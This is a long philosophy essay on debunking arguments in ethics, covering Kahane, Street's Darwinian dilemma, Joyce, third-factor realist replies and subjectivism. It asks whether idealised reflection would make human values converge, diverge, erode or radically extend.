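# Debunking arguments and whether moral reflection unifies or erodes human values

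## Debunking, reflection and four ways values could change

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses its justification because of what caused it. People use such arguments against religious beliefs and political opinions, and philosophers have applied them to morality in particular. If natural selection, a religious upbringing or some accident of family life explains why a person holds a moral conviction, that person may wonder whether to keep it. This raises the larger question of what would happen to people's values if they knew all such explanations and could reason about them far better than anyone can now.

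Psychologists have studied why people are firmly convinced that sex between a brother and sister is wrong, even when both are consenting adults. In *Does morality have a biological basis?*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003) asked 186 students at a Californian university to rank nineteen acts by other people from least to most wrong. The acts ranged from smoking cannabis to a man killing his wife, and included consensual sex and marriage between siblings. The more years students had lived with siblings of the opposite sex, the more wrong they tended to rank the two incest items. This held even when the siblings were not blood relatives, and students' beliefs about their relatedness made no difference once the researchers had controlled for years spent together. The researchers propose that growing up with another child was a good sign of kinship for most of human history. In their account,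 an evolved system responds to that sign with sexual aversion, which carries over into judgements about strangers.

Suppose one of these students, who grew up with two brothers, reads the results. She learns that the strength of her conviction about what two strangers do depends partly on how long she lived with her brothers. That has no bearing on whether the strangers did anything wrong.

The evidence for this causal story is decent but thin in places. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, found that years lived with an opposite-sex sibling predicted moral opposition to sibling incest, while years with a same-sex sibling did not. The effect appeared only in people who had not seen their mother caring for that sibling as a newborn, and the moral comparisons rested on groups of 47 and 30 people. Lespiau and Kaminski (2016), in *Fitness Costs Predict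 Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, gave incest stories to 140 women. Years lived with a brother had no significant effect on disgust and a borderline one on moral judgement (p = 0.052), while years lived with a sister predicted harsher judgement, which the theory does not predict. Some of their stories involved the participant or her own siblings, so the two designs do not match exactly. In any case, the philosophical question is what follows for a conviction if it has a cause like this.

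### The two premises

The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduced arguments of this kind to a short schema, in which S is a person, p is what the person believes and X is the cause:

- *Causal premise.* X explains S's belief that p.
- *Epistemic premise.* X is an off-track process.
- *Conclusion.* S's belief that p is unjustified.

An off-track process is a way of forming beliefs that would produce the same belief whether or not it were true. If someone flips a coin to decide whether to believe a rumour, the coin explains the belief and would have landed the same way had the rumour been false, so the belief is unjustified. Bias can work in much the same way. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who admires what her son does but would have admired the opposite just as much. He may have behaved well, but her admiration is not evidence that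 he did.

The best-known moral application concerns runaway trolleys. Many people would divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, yet think it wrong to push someone onto the track to save the same five. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggested that natural selection gave humans a strong aversion to violence at close quarters, which is ancient, but not to killing at a distance by throwing a switch, which is recent. The philosopher Peter Singer added that the age of a method of killing cannot matter morally. In the schema, p is the belief that pushing is worse than diverting, and X is the evolved aversion. If X would make pushing seem worse whether or not it was worse, the belief is unjustified. Greene and Singer count this against deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they do more good, and in favour of utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever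 produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally.

The causal premise holds only if the off-track cause leaves no room for a process that does track the truth. Finding an off-track cause isn't enough, because any full explanation of a belief includes something irrelevant to its truth. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have taken up physics had he been a better musician, which does nothing to discredit relativity. So the student with two brothers has less to worry about than she might think. The researchers linked her childhood to how high she placed two acts on a list, which is a matter of degree. Why she thinks incest is wrong at all remains open, and if part of the answer is an argument about, say, power within families, the debunking argument doesn't undermine that part.

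### Undermining, refuting and the genetic fallacy

A successful debunking argument still leaves open whether the belief is true. Epistemologists call a reason to give up a previously well-grounded belief a "defeater", and they distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false, while an undermining defeater only removes support for it. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, illustrates the second kind with doctored evidence. A detective who learns that someone planted the bloodstain loses a reason to think the suspect guilty but, unlike one who finds a solid alibi, gains no reason to think the suspect innocent. Debunking arguments are undermining defeaters, so someone who accepts the trolley argument has one reason fewer to think pushing wrong, and no new reason to think it right. There may also be a debunking explanation for the opposite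 belief.

Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, argues that a debunker must bring evidence that a mistake is likely, not merely possible. Vavova compares two people who challenge your belief that a wall is green. A sceptic points out that your senses might be deceiving you, while an optometrist has run tests that suggest you are colour-blind. Most people dismiss the sceptic, who offers only a possibility of error, but no sensible person would ignore the optometrist's tests. Without evidence of that kind, the facts about evolution or upbringing add nothing to a general doubt that applies equally to every belief.

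Critics often accuse debunkers of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging the reasons for a belief by what caused it. The accusation is sometimes right. Kahane cites a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from an agonising skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if that were true, Marx gave reasons for his ideas, and a critic has to find a fault in those reasons. But arguments about value usually end in an intuition that nothing further supports, such as the intuition that pain is bad in itself. If an off-track process explains that intuition, the belief has no other support. This is partly why morality is more vulnerable to debunking than physics.

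Some discoveries about origins fall in between. Prescott-Couch (2023), in *Genealogy beyond Debunking*, imagines realising that he thinks classical music is valuable only because everyone around him assumes so. The discovery might prompt him to look for better grounds. But so might a friend asking why he was so sure, and a friend's question is not evidence against the value of classical music.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already made much of this distinction in *Methods of Ethics*. He observed that every belief has causes, so having a cause cannot by itself discredit one. Nor can we demand proof that a belief's causes tend to make it true, because the premises of that proof would also be caused beliefs and would need proofs of their own. The critic must therefore show that the causes "are of a kind that tend to produce invalid beliefs". Sidgwick allowed that some ethical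 beliefs might be discredited this way, though he thought no theory of origins could discredit them all. Kahane's standard is a little easier to meet, because the critic need not show that the causes tend towards error. A belief based on a coin toss is unjustified even though the coin gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time.

### Kinds of debunking and their early history

Kahane sorts debunking arguments by whether the cause they cite is psychological, historical or evolutionary. Psychological causes include bias and wishful thinking, as with the doting mother. Historical causes lie in a society's past. Singer, for example, suspects that common views on abortion and euthanasia are a residue of two thousand years of Christian dominance. The evolutionary cause is natural selection. More than one kind of argument can apply to the same belief, because a cause within a person's lifetime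 is compatible with a cause in the history of the species. Years spent with a brother may explain why one student judges incest more harshly than another, while natural selection explains why such years affect people's judgments of incest at all.

Evolutionary debunking arguments go back to Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours, but he did not expect that conscience to be the same as ours. If people grew up under the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. This passage alarmed reviewers. Mogensen quotes one who complained that it made the sense of right and wrong the result of "a series of accidents", and another, Frances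 Power Cobbe, who thought it reduced conscience to a provincial prejudice.

Darwin also expressed a wider worry in a letter to the writer William Graham of 3 July 1881. He wrote of his inward conviction that the universe is not the result of chance, and then of a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind descended from lower animals are trustworthy. Graham replied that he did not see why animal origins would make them untrustworthy. Later writers often quote the letter as if Darwin had doubted all human knowledge. Wollen (2021) rejects this reading in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, after examining Darwin's correspondence and autobiographical writings.

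Friedrich Nietzsche is the standard example of a historical debunker. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he traced the morality of equality and compassion to a priestly caste who resented their masters and relabelled the masters' virtues as evil. Readers have usually taken this as a debunking argument, but there are good reasons to doubt that. Prescott-Couch points out that a charge of unreliable origins would apply equally to the masters' self-glorifying morality, though Nietzsche's main target was the slaves' morality. Queloz and Cueni (2019), in *Nietzsche as a Critic of Genealogical Debunking*, quote his remark that a morality could have grown out of an error without this touching "the problem of its value". On their reading, he was attacking the assumption that values need a pure origin.

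The evolutionary version returned in the 1970s with sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behaviour. Its best-known advocate, E. O. Wilson, wanted biologists to take ethics over from philosophers for a time. The philosopher Michael Ruse concluded in 1986 that morality is an illusion with a genetic source. Few moral philosophers paid much attention until Richard Joyce and Sharon Street published their arguments in the 2000s. Street's argument poses a dilemma for anyone who believes in values independent of human attitudes. Mogensen thinks the emphasis of the debate has shifted for the worse. Darwin's reviewers worried that human morality might easily have been different, whereas recent debunkers worry that selection favoured useful moral beliefs whether or not they were true. He calls the older worry "contingency anxiety" and argues that it is the sounder basis for debunking,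 because it reduces to the question of how much weight to give the intuitions of people who disagree.

### What there is to be right about

Whether an off-track cause matters depends on what, if anything, makes a moral belief true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, even attitudes after reflection. On this view, cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it after long thought. Subjectivism is the view that what is valuable for someone depends on that person's attitudes, either their present ones or those they would have after ideal reflection. Kahane argues that debunkers need something like realism, because if a person's deepest concerns are the source of value, there is no independent fact that those concerns could fail to match.

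Nihilism is the view that nothing is right, wrong or valuable. A debunking argument alone cannot establish it, because removing the support for a belief does not show that the belief is false.

Reflective equilibrium, the intended end point of moral thinking, is the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Someone who believes in saving the greater number but recoils from pushing a man off a bridge to do so has to revise one of these views or find a principle that accommodates both. A debunking argument disqualifies some of the judgements used in this process, along with any principle the person accepted only because it fitted them. Idealised reflection is the same process carried out with more knowledge, time and reasoning ability than anyone has.

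### Four outcomes

Reflection of this kind could change values in at least four ways, and Darwin's bees illustrate two of them. *Divergence* means that people end up further apart. Darwin expected it at least between species. If bees and humans had equal intellects, he thought, each would reason its way to duties that appal the other. *Convergence* means that people end up agreeing. Sidgwick, reviewing the bee passage, felt sure that "a superior bee" would want a milder solution to the problem of population. He seemed to assume that enough intelligence would lead any creature towards something like humane opinion. Darwin doubted it because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls.

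*Erosion* means that people lose confidence in their values or that the values lose force. Queloz and Cueni describe it as a stage in the loss of religious faith. Some atheists stop believing in God but keep Christian morality largely unchanged. Others go on to notice that their values now lack the kind of origin they thought values must have, and conclude that nothing has value. On Queloz and Cueni's reading, Nietzsche thought people could get past this stage by no longer requiring such an origin, so reflection need not end in erosion.

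*Radical extension* is following one principle far past common judgement. Greene asks his readers to suppose that they feel little for starving children far away only because their ancestors could never have met anyone so distant. If so, living in luxury while the children go without seems hard to defend, and concern for those nearby grows into an enormous duty to everyone. Kahane replies that caring about nobody would also be consistent. Evolution explains concern for people nearby just as well as indifference to people far off. If it is pointless for a man to count the blades of grass in his own garden, he does not improve matters by counting all the grass in the world. The same explanation can therefore lead one person to radical extension and another to erosion, depending on whether each finds it easier to give up the indifference or the concern.

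The four changes can also occur together. Agreement is a relation between people, while erosion and extension can happen to one person alone. If everyone in a population came to value nothing, for example, their values would have both eroded and converged.

Most people meet few debunking explanations and do not follow them very far. The students who ranked incest knew their own family histories but, according to the researchers, were not conscious of the process that linked those histories to their judgements. Someone with a full knowledge of psychology and history might have a causal explanation for almost every conviction, and would see implications that others miss. Some theories of value also depend on how such reflection would turn out. Subjectivists who appeal to ideal reflection need some values to survive it. Proposals to act on humanity's extrapolated volition (roughly, what people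 would want if they knew more and thought faster) require different people's reflections to agree to some extent.

Nobody has observed idealised reflection, so all the evidence is indirect. Philosophical arguments and models of idealised reflection can show which assumptions lead to which outcome, but not which assumptions real minds would keep. Experimenters can tell people where a belief came from, or make them think for longer, and measure what changes, but only over brief periods of reflection. Surveys of professional ethicists and histories of communities that reasoned hard about morality cover years of reflection, but these people chose that life and may have differed from others at the start. Kahane mentions an example of this from Tim Mulgan. Philosophers largely agree that Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which would give its user any pleasant experience, refutes the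 view that only pleasure is good. Many undergraduates find the thought experiment unconvincing, and few of them become philosophers.

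## The evolutionary argument against mind-independent values

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) presents the best-known modern debunking argument, which holds that natural selection poses a problem for the theory that values are independent of people's attitudes. The argument covers every judgement about what is good or what someone has reason to do, so it applies to the belief that your own survival matters as well as to moral beliefs. Street also responds to the hope that careful reasoning will correct whatever mistakes evolution left in us.

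### Street's dilemma

Street starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced the content of human value judgements. An animal that took danger to its life as a reason to do something would run off cliffs and seek out predators, and would leave few descendants. To support the claim, she sets six judgements that people in many cultures make beside six reversed ones that people could make but rarely do. Four of the pairs are:

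| Common judgement | Reversed judgement |
|---|---|
| If something would help you survive, that is a reason to do it. | If something would help you survive, that is a reason not to do it. |
| You owe more to your own children than to strangers. | You owe more to strangers than to your own children. |
| If someone treats you well, you have a reason to return the favour. | If someone treats you well, you have a reason to harm them. |
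| If someone harms you on purpose, you have a reason to avoid or punish them. | If someone harms you on purpose, you have a reason to seek them out and reward them. |

Biology offers explanations for the judgements that we should favour our children and return favours. Parents who favour their children help spread the genes they share with them (kin selection), and returning favours is advantageous when the other party is likely to help again (reciprocal altruism). If most people made the opposite judgements, Street says, that would be powerful evidence that selection had not influenced our values much.

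In Street's account, natural selection acted on unreflective tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another, rather than on finished beliefs. A chimpanzee may have such a tendency when it helps a companion that groomed it. Culture and reflection then built full judgements on these tendencies and sometimes overrode them, but with different tendencies, people would probably have reached different judgements. If humans had evolved like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's children, and the children's mothers might not hold it against them for long. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and claims only that her conclusions follow if the account is roughly right.

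A realist then has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths about value. Street compares the view that there is no relation to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might get there, but only by luck. Since the range of possible value judgements is enormous, it would take extraordinary luck for selection to have pushed people towards the true ones. A realist who denies any relation should therefore conclude that most of our value judgements are probably wrong, which hardly any realist wants to accept.

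If there is instead a relation, the obvious explanation is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value, which Street calls the tracking account. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested something similar, that selection may have favoured our ability to respond to reasons much as it favoured speed in cheetahs. On Street's rival explanation, the adaptive link account, a value judgement connects a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the thought was true.

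Street treats these as competing scientific explanations and thinks the adaptive link account is clearly better. It is simpler, because it does without independent truths about value. It also explains more clearly why the judgements were useful. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but nothing similar happens to an animal that misses a moral truth. Finally, it explains more of our judgements. Humans tend to think they should favour their own group over outsiders, and many people now think this is a mistake. Selection can explain the tendency even if the judgement is false, but the tracking account cannot. Selection can also explain why nobody takes the fact that something is purple as a reason to scream at it, whereas a defender of the tracking account can only say that it isn't one.

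### Contaminated tools

A realist might accept that evolution distorted people's values and reply that people have been correcting for this through reflection ever since. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but her objection concerns how reflection works.

A person can assess one value judgement only by relying, at least for the time being, on other value judgements. Someone who wonders whether she should favour her own children over strangers may test this against her belief that need matters more than kinship, and then test that belief against her conviction that parents have special duties. Facts help at each stage. She can find out what her money would do for a stranger, for example, but she can't learn from facts alone whether she ought to give it. She never uses a standard from outside her own value judgements. If natural selection distorted most of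 them, it also distorted the ones she uses for testing. Street compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

Suppose a laboratory has ten thermometers that all read five degrees too high, and one of them has a further fault. Comparing them will expose the one that disagrees with the rest, but it will never reveal the five-degree error, however clever or patient the technician is, because all ten share it.

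Idealised reflection, with more time, intelligence and factual knowledge, might change people's values greatly and even lead them to agree. But if realism is true and people share a distorted starting point, their agreement would be weak evidence that they had found the truth, because the distortion might explain it. Street herself concludes that realism is mistaken and that values depend on people's attitudes.

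### Joyce's pill

Richard Joyce published a parallel argument in the same year, in *The Evolution of Morality*. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (FitzPatrick 2017) retells its best-known example. You believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, then discover that this belief comes entirely from a pill someone slipped you. A lottery decided whether you got that pill or one that would have made you believe he won. Your belief may be true, but you can hardly remain confident of it.

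Joyce's evolutionary story explains why humans make moral judgements at all, whatever their content. According to Levy and Levy's summary in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* (2020), he thinks early humans gained from cooperation in the long run but were constantly tempted to cheat. People who saw cooperation as morally required found it easier to resist, so selection favoured a capacity for moral thought. Because moral truths play no part in this explanation, Joyce concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified. He nevertheless recommends keeping moral language as a useful fiction. Someone who took his advice would lose her moral beliefs but keep most of the habits that went with them, which is a milder kind of erosion than giving up on values altogether.

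The pill victim can check her belief against a history book. People have no similar check on their moral beliefs unless they have some source of moral knowledge that evolution did not distort. Realists who reject the contaminated tools argument usually claim that reasoning is such a source.

### Can reasoning become independent of its starting points?

FitzPatrick accepts that natural selection favored moral beliefs that led to more offspring, whether or not they were true. In his view, it follows only that selection did not make our moral capacities reliable. People may have trained those capacities since then. Selection did not prepare hunter-gatherers for quantum physics or algebraic topology either, yet their descendants do both well.

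FitzPatrick also questions whether science can fully explain moral beliefs. If someone believes that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the right explanation may be that she has understood Euclid's proof. Similarly, a realist can say that people believe the Taliban were wrong to try to kill Malala Yousafzai for campaigning for girls' education because they have recognised the reasons why the attack was wrong. A debunker who insists that the belief was produced only by causes unresponsive to moral truth has assumed that this explanation fails. FitzPatrick claims only that nothing in biology rules out the realist explanation, not that he has shown it to be correct.

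McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, replies that moral reflection has to begin somewhere, since nobody can ask whether an act is wrong without some prior idea of what makes acts wrong. FitzPatrick appeals to background standards of human excellence, but if people reached those standards by reflection, the explanation is circular. If they learned them through emotional experience, then evolution influenced the standards, because it shaped our emotions. Replying that people can train their emotions well assumes that someone already knows which training is good.

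McKay compares the situation to that of a scientist whose assistants have given him inaccurate data. Careful thought alone cannot make the data accurate. The scientist might rescue something by using knowledge from another source, but McKay thinks morality has no other source. The problem does not arise for mathematics and physics because their starting points were useful only if roughly true. Primates who could not count or who misjudged causes tended to die sooner.

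FitzPatrick answers part of this by arguing that our ancestors also needed accurate evaluations, for instance of hunting partners, places to live and mushrooms. But evaluating a mushroom means judging it against an aim such as staying alive. Selection could well have made people good at that without making them good at judging which aims are worth having, which is the ability in dispute.

Another option, proposed by the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, is to start from moral beliefs that brought no reproductive advantage, such as the belief that all people have equal moral value. McKay objects that our best explanation of why any basic mental capacity tracks truth is that selection favoured accuracy, so a capacity that selection did not shape would be suspect too. Saying that "cruelty is wrong" is true by virtue of its concepts does not help either. Anyone who understands the word "mermaid"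 knows that mermaids have tails, but this does not show that mermaids exist.

Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, uses an imagined case to show what careful reasoning from a bad start might look like. Human explorers meet a species much like us, the Transarcturians, who regard large areas of their planet as forbidden but can give no further reason for avoiding them. The explorers conclude that the zones once held radioactive thorium, which damaged reproductive cells, and that selection gave the Transarcturians an aversion that outlasted the danger. The Transarcturians' philosophers dispute whether the rule is to minimise the total time anyone spends in the zones, or whether each person has a duty to stay out that other duties can outweigh. Centuries of this debate might have produced a more consistent theory of forbiddenness, but it would not have led them to the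 thorium, and learning that their belief came from it should shake their confidence.

The case against reflection depends on people's starting judgements being fundamentally mistaken, as the Transarcturians' are. McKay allows that people could gain some distance from their evolved intuitions, but argues that this is not enough if the intuitions are radically misleading. If some starting judgements are sound, people could use them to correct the others through reflection, as they seem to have done with prejudice against outsiders. The argument therefore depends largely on whether a realist may claim to know that some starting judgements are sound.

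### Replies that begin with a moral truth

Several realists have argued that Street overlooked a possible relation between selection and value. Their proposals are called "third-factor" explanations because they cite something that both influenced our moral beliefs and helps to make them true. David Enoch's version assumes that survival is good. Selection led people to value what helped them survive, so on this assumption many of their value judgements are true, even though selection did not favour those judgements for being true. In Erik Wielenberg's version, if the mental capacities that allow a creature to believe it has rights also give it rights, then any creature that holds the belief is correct.

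Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that selection made people enjoy nourishing food, sex and the welfare of their children, and that people came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it, then selection gave people value beliefs and also made those beliefs true, without having to track evaluative truths. If pleasure is not usually good and pain not usually bad, then most of our value judgements are probably false, and Skarsaune thinks a realist can calmly accept this. He also argues that evolved tendencies unrelated to pleasure and pain are weaker than Street suggests. As evidence, he notes that Christian ethics rejects returning harm for harm, that Nietzsche and some of his followers did not admire altruism, and that most people he knows reject giving outsiders a lower moral status.

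Critics say that these replies beg the question. Koon gives the example of Alex, whose colleague tells him that his coffee contained a drug that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. On his way home Alex sees three geese and reasons that he can't be hallucinating, because he can see them. But he is not entitled to rely on his eyesight to show that his eyesight is working. Koon calls the colleague's warning *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well someone's judgement is working. On a view called calibrationism, anyone who receives such evidence must set aside the suspect judgements and estimate their own reliability from whatever else they know. A realist who says that survival or pleasure is good is relying on moral intuition, which is what the debunker has called into question.

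The charge is fair to Enoch and Wielenberg if the calibrationist rule is correct. Skarsaune's position is slightly different because he never asserts that pleasure is good, and only shows what would follow if it were and if it were not. This refutes Street's claim that tracking is the only relation a realist can offer, but it gives no reason to think that pleasure is good. Koon describes the rule that suspect judgements should be set aside as the least secure part of his argument. Other philosophers think a person should weigh all the evidence together, including judgements from the suspect faculty, and on that view a very firm moral conviction might survive.

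Vavova raised a different problem in 2014. Judging whether moral beliefs are likely to be mistaken requires some assumptions about what morality is like. If the debunker forbids every moral assumption, nobody can say that the beliefs selection favoured differ from the true ones. If the debunker allows some, realists can use them to show that many evolved beliefs are correct.

Koon disagrees with Vavova and offers an example. A physicist hands Pete a clicking box and says that it detects "morphic resonance fields", which are new to Pete. Pete rings the manufacturer and learns that the box is a defective metronome. He should stop trusting it as a detector, though he has no idea what the fields are or whether they exist. Koon explains this by saying that things made or selected for one purpose are usually useless for most others. This seems right as a general rule, but Pete has no prior reason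 to connect metronomes with such fields, whereas morality seems to most people to have a lot to do with cooperation, which is what selection supposedly shaped our moral sense for. Koon replies that this impression is itself a moral intuition and has to be set aside. So the reply to Vavova depends on the same disputed rule as the reply to Enoch.

Some critics also object that debunking arguments undermine themselves, since principles about what it is reasonable to believe are evaluative too, and selection presumably influenced them. Koon (2024) replies in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* that this objection applies only to people who attack moral realism while remaining realists about the norms of reasoning. Others can say that those norms depend on us, or that they are illusions as well. The last answer is consistent, but someone who accepted it would lose confidence in the standards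 of reflection along with her moral beliefs.

### Could our moral beliefs easily have been different?

Debunkers say that our moral beliefs have no suitable connection with moral truth, and McKay notes that they mean different things by this. Some mean that people would have held the same beliefs even if the moral truths had been different. *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism* (Isserow 2019) cites Justin Clarke-Doane for this reading, and Clarke-Doane has done much to bring out a difficulty with it. Many realists hold that basic moral truths are necessary, as the truths of arithmetic are. If cruelty for fun could not have been anything but wrong, there is no useful answer to the question of what people would have believed had it been right. Kahane's definition of an off-track process faces the same difficulty, since it refers to what someone would believe if the belief were not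 true.

McKay avoids this problem by asking what is conceivable instead of what is possible. We can conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which the moral truths differ but people have the same intuitions. It is unclear how much this proves. We can perhaps conceive, just as loosely, of arithmetic being different while everyone still believes that two and two make four, and few people would give up arithmetic for that reason.

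The alternative is to leave the truths fixed and ask whether the beliefs could easily have been different. This question applies even to necessary truths, because a person can be wrong about them. Koon defends an argument of this kind with a comparison to a roulette wheel on which each pocket stands for a different set of moral beliefs and the sets largely contradict one another. Most of the sets must then contain many false beliefs, so anyone who got their morality from a spin of the wheel has reason to distrust it. We can know this without making any moral assumptions.

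Koon compares evolution to roulette, using chimpanzees and bonobos as an example. They share 99.6% of their genes, but chimpanzees are violent and male-dominated while bonobos are much more peaceful. The primatologist Richard Wrangham attributes the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River and were absent from the south bank, where bonobos evolved. Koon argues that if a few thousand gorillas could make that much difference, small changes in our own past could have left us with very different moral instincts.

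Koon makes an exception for instincts that almost any ancestral environment would have favoured, such as mothers' affection for their children and the disposition to see one's own pain as bad. Skarsaune relies on similar judgements, so an argument from evolutionary luck is weakest against the judgements that best support his view.

The comparison also assumes that creatures with different instincts would end up with different moral beliefs. Darwin and Sidgwick disagreed about this in the case of the bees, and if Sidgwick was right, several different sets of instincts might lead to the same moral beliefs. Koon's evidence comes from animals that do not reflect on their instincts, so it cannot settle how far reflection would bring the moral beliefs of different creatures closer together.

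### How good is the evolutionary story?

All of this assumes that natural selection shaped human moral beliefs, which Levy and Levy doubt. They accuse Street of choosing convenient examples. Many people believe that racism is deplorable, that they should not eat meat or that the interests of future generations matter, and it is hard to see how such beliefs helped anyone's ancestors to reproduce. Other beliefs, such as that contraception is wrong or that philandering is permissible, look useful for reproduction but are far from universal. Moral attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have also changed within centuries or decades, much faster than biological evolution.

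They also think the biological theories explain less than Street supposes. Models of kin selection and reciprocal altruism concern behaviour and leave open what an animal believes or feels. Kin selection favours helping a relative only when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper, and in some conditions it predicts conflict between parents and offspring. The common judgements also seem less common than claimed. Almost every society restricts harm, but societies differ over whom people may harm and when. Experimenters found large differences in what people offered and accepted in bargaining games across a wide range of societies.

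They find Joyce's hypothesis no more convincing. He relied on studies in which American children from about the age of three distinguished moral rules, such as not hurting people, from conventions. Later researchers found that where people draw this line varies with culture. In one comparison, Indians tended to moralise matters of food, clothing and sex that Americans regarded as conventional. Researchers using brain imaging have not found a region that is active in all and only moral judgements, although a capacity might evolve without having its own region. Isserow adds that evolution may not have needed moral judgement to keep people cooperating, because emotions such as guilt could do that. She also finds a tension in Joyce's account. He holds that morality requires language, but language probably depends on a good deal of cooperation, so people would already have been cooperating extensively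 before they had moral beliefs to help them.

In *The evolution of moral belief*, Dale (2022) accepts much of this but defends a more modest claim. He proposes that humans inherited a general capacity to learn norms, along with emotional biases that make some norms more likely to catch on. This would explain why many norms are nearly universal in outline but differ in detail. Almost every recorded society forbids incest, though some Bedouin groups encourage marriage between first cousins. Cultures forbid different meats, but in a survey of 78 cultures, meat was by far the most common subject of food taboos, which fits an inherited disgust at a food that often carries disease.

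Dale's model fits the evidence better than Street's or Joyce's, partly because it predicts less. He says it would fail if taboos in different cultures concerned wholly unrelated things, which is an easy test to pass. It also gives weaker support to debunking arguments, because Dale claims only that selection explains most moral beliefs to a significant extent and allows that other influences may operate even at the most basic level. If so, selection may not have contaminated all the tools we use in moral reflection.

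Whether that helps the realist depends on what the other influences were. Levy and Levy think the main one was culture, and they suggest that social learning may favour beliefs that are consistent and well supported by evidence, as it has in science. McKay thinks cultural selection is as insensitive to moral truth as natural selection. A ban on contraception can spread because those who accept it have more children, and a duty to impose one's way of life on others can spread by conquest. Both processes surely occur, but nobody has measured their relative importance for moral beliefs. If culture was the main influence, different societies would begin with different distortions. Comparing their moralities could then expose some errors that no single society would notice, but there would be less reason to expect people from different societies to end up agreeing.

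Isserow argues more generally that, because the evidence is weak, we cannot currently tell whether the true history of morality would debunk it, and that this ignorance may itself be a reason for scepticism. Isserow's argument falls somewhere between the sceptic's and the optometrist's in Vavova's comparison, because there is a serious hypothesis on which our moral faculties are faulty, but we do not yet have the evidence to confirm it or rule it out.

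## Why subjectivists are less exposed to debunking, and where they still are

Street ends her 2006 paper by explaining how antirealists avoid the dilemma. Her example is constructivism, the view that truths about value are whatever follows from the standpoint of someone who already values things. On the version Street sketches, a person has a reason to do something if, in reflective equilibrium, she would judge that she does. Natural selection, upbringing and much else gave her the values she starts with, and what she has reason to do depends on how those values stand up when she tests them against one another.

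On this view, the agreement between selection and value is no coincidence. Almost everyone thinks it is bad to break a leg, as selection would have led them to think. A realist has to say that selection helped people recognise a badness that was already there. Street writes instead that before there was life, "nothing was valuable". On her account, selection led creatures to mind broken bones, and broken bones are bad for them because they mind and would still mind after reflection.

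### One father, two theories

A father might believe that he ought to put his daughter's needs before those of a stranger's child. If he reads about kin selection, he will learn that parents who felt this way left more descendants, so he would probably feel this way whether or not parents really had special duties.

If he is a realist, he thinks his belief describes a fact that would hold even if no parent had ever loved a child. But he has just learned that the belief's main cause has no connection with that fact. Unless he has independent grounds for the belief, or can defend one of the realist replies to Street, he should be less confident that he owes his daughter anything special. He would presumably go on loving her, but he could no longer treat the strength of his love as evidence of a duty.

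If he is instead a subjectivist, what he ought to do depends on what he would value after reflection, and his love for his daughter is a large part of that. Kin selection explains how he came to love her, but this explanation gives him no more reason to doubt that she matters to him than an evolutionary explanation of his liking for salt gives him to doubt that he likes salt.

A subjectivist father can still make moral mistakes. If he sits on a panel that awards school places, he may think he should favour his daughter, although this conflicts with a belief in fairness that he would keep on reflection. Street gives the example of a man who thinks that belonging to an out-group is a reason to treat someone worse. The man is wrong if he would drop this judgement in reflective equilibrium. A subjectivist can also be wrong about his own attitudes. A father who is sure that he would always put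 his daughter first may believe this through wishful thinking, which is an unreliable guide to what he values.

The subjectivist's advantage extends beyond evolutionary arguments. Street points out that she could have built her dilemma on any cause that shaped enough of our values, as long as scientists can explain its effects without mentioning independent truths about value. If culture had more influence than selection, as Levy and Levy think, realists must ask whether culture tracked the truth, while subjectivists can leave the question of causes to scientists and historians.

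Kahane argues that the philosopher Bernard Williams, who opposed utilitarianism and also rejected realism, had no reason to be impressed by Greene's and Singer's debunking of the intuition against pushing. A realist with the same intuition does have to answer them. Two people could therefore agree about the trolleys, the psychology and the evolutionary history, and only one of them would have to reconsider. Someone who converted to realism might even have to give up Kant's ethics for utilitarianism. This is odd, because philosophers usually expect a theory about the nature of value to leave people's particular values unchanged.

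Street can defend becoming a subjectivist in order to keep one's values, though the move may seem suspiciously convenient. She treats realism as a claim about value, which has to fit our other value judgements, so if it implies that most of them are wrong, that counts against it. Joyce treats realism about morality as a claim about what moral words mean. On his view, if people use "wrong" to describe facts that are independent of attitudes, finding that such facts are hard to know doesn't change the word's meaning. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, doubts more generally that Street can get from evolution to subjectivism. He grants that evolution profoundly affected our judgements but argues that, for the most part, nothing follows about what ultimately grounds them.

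### Debunking without realism

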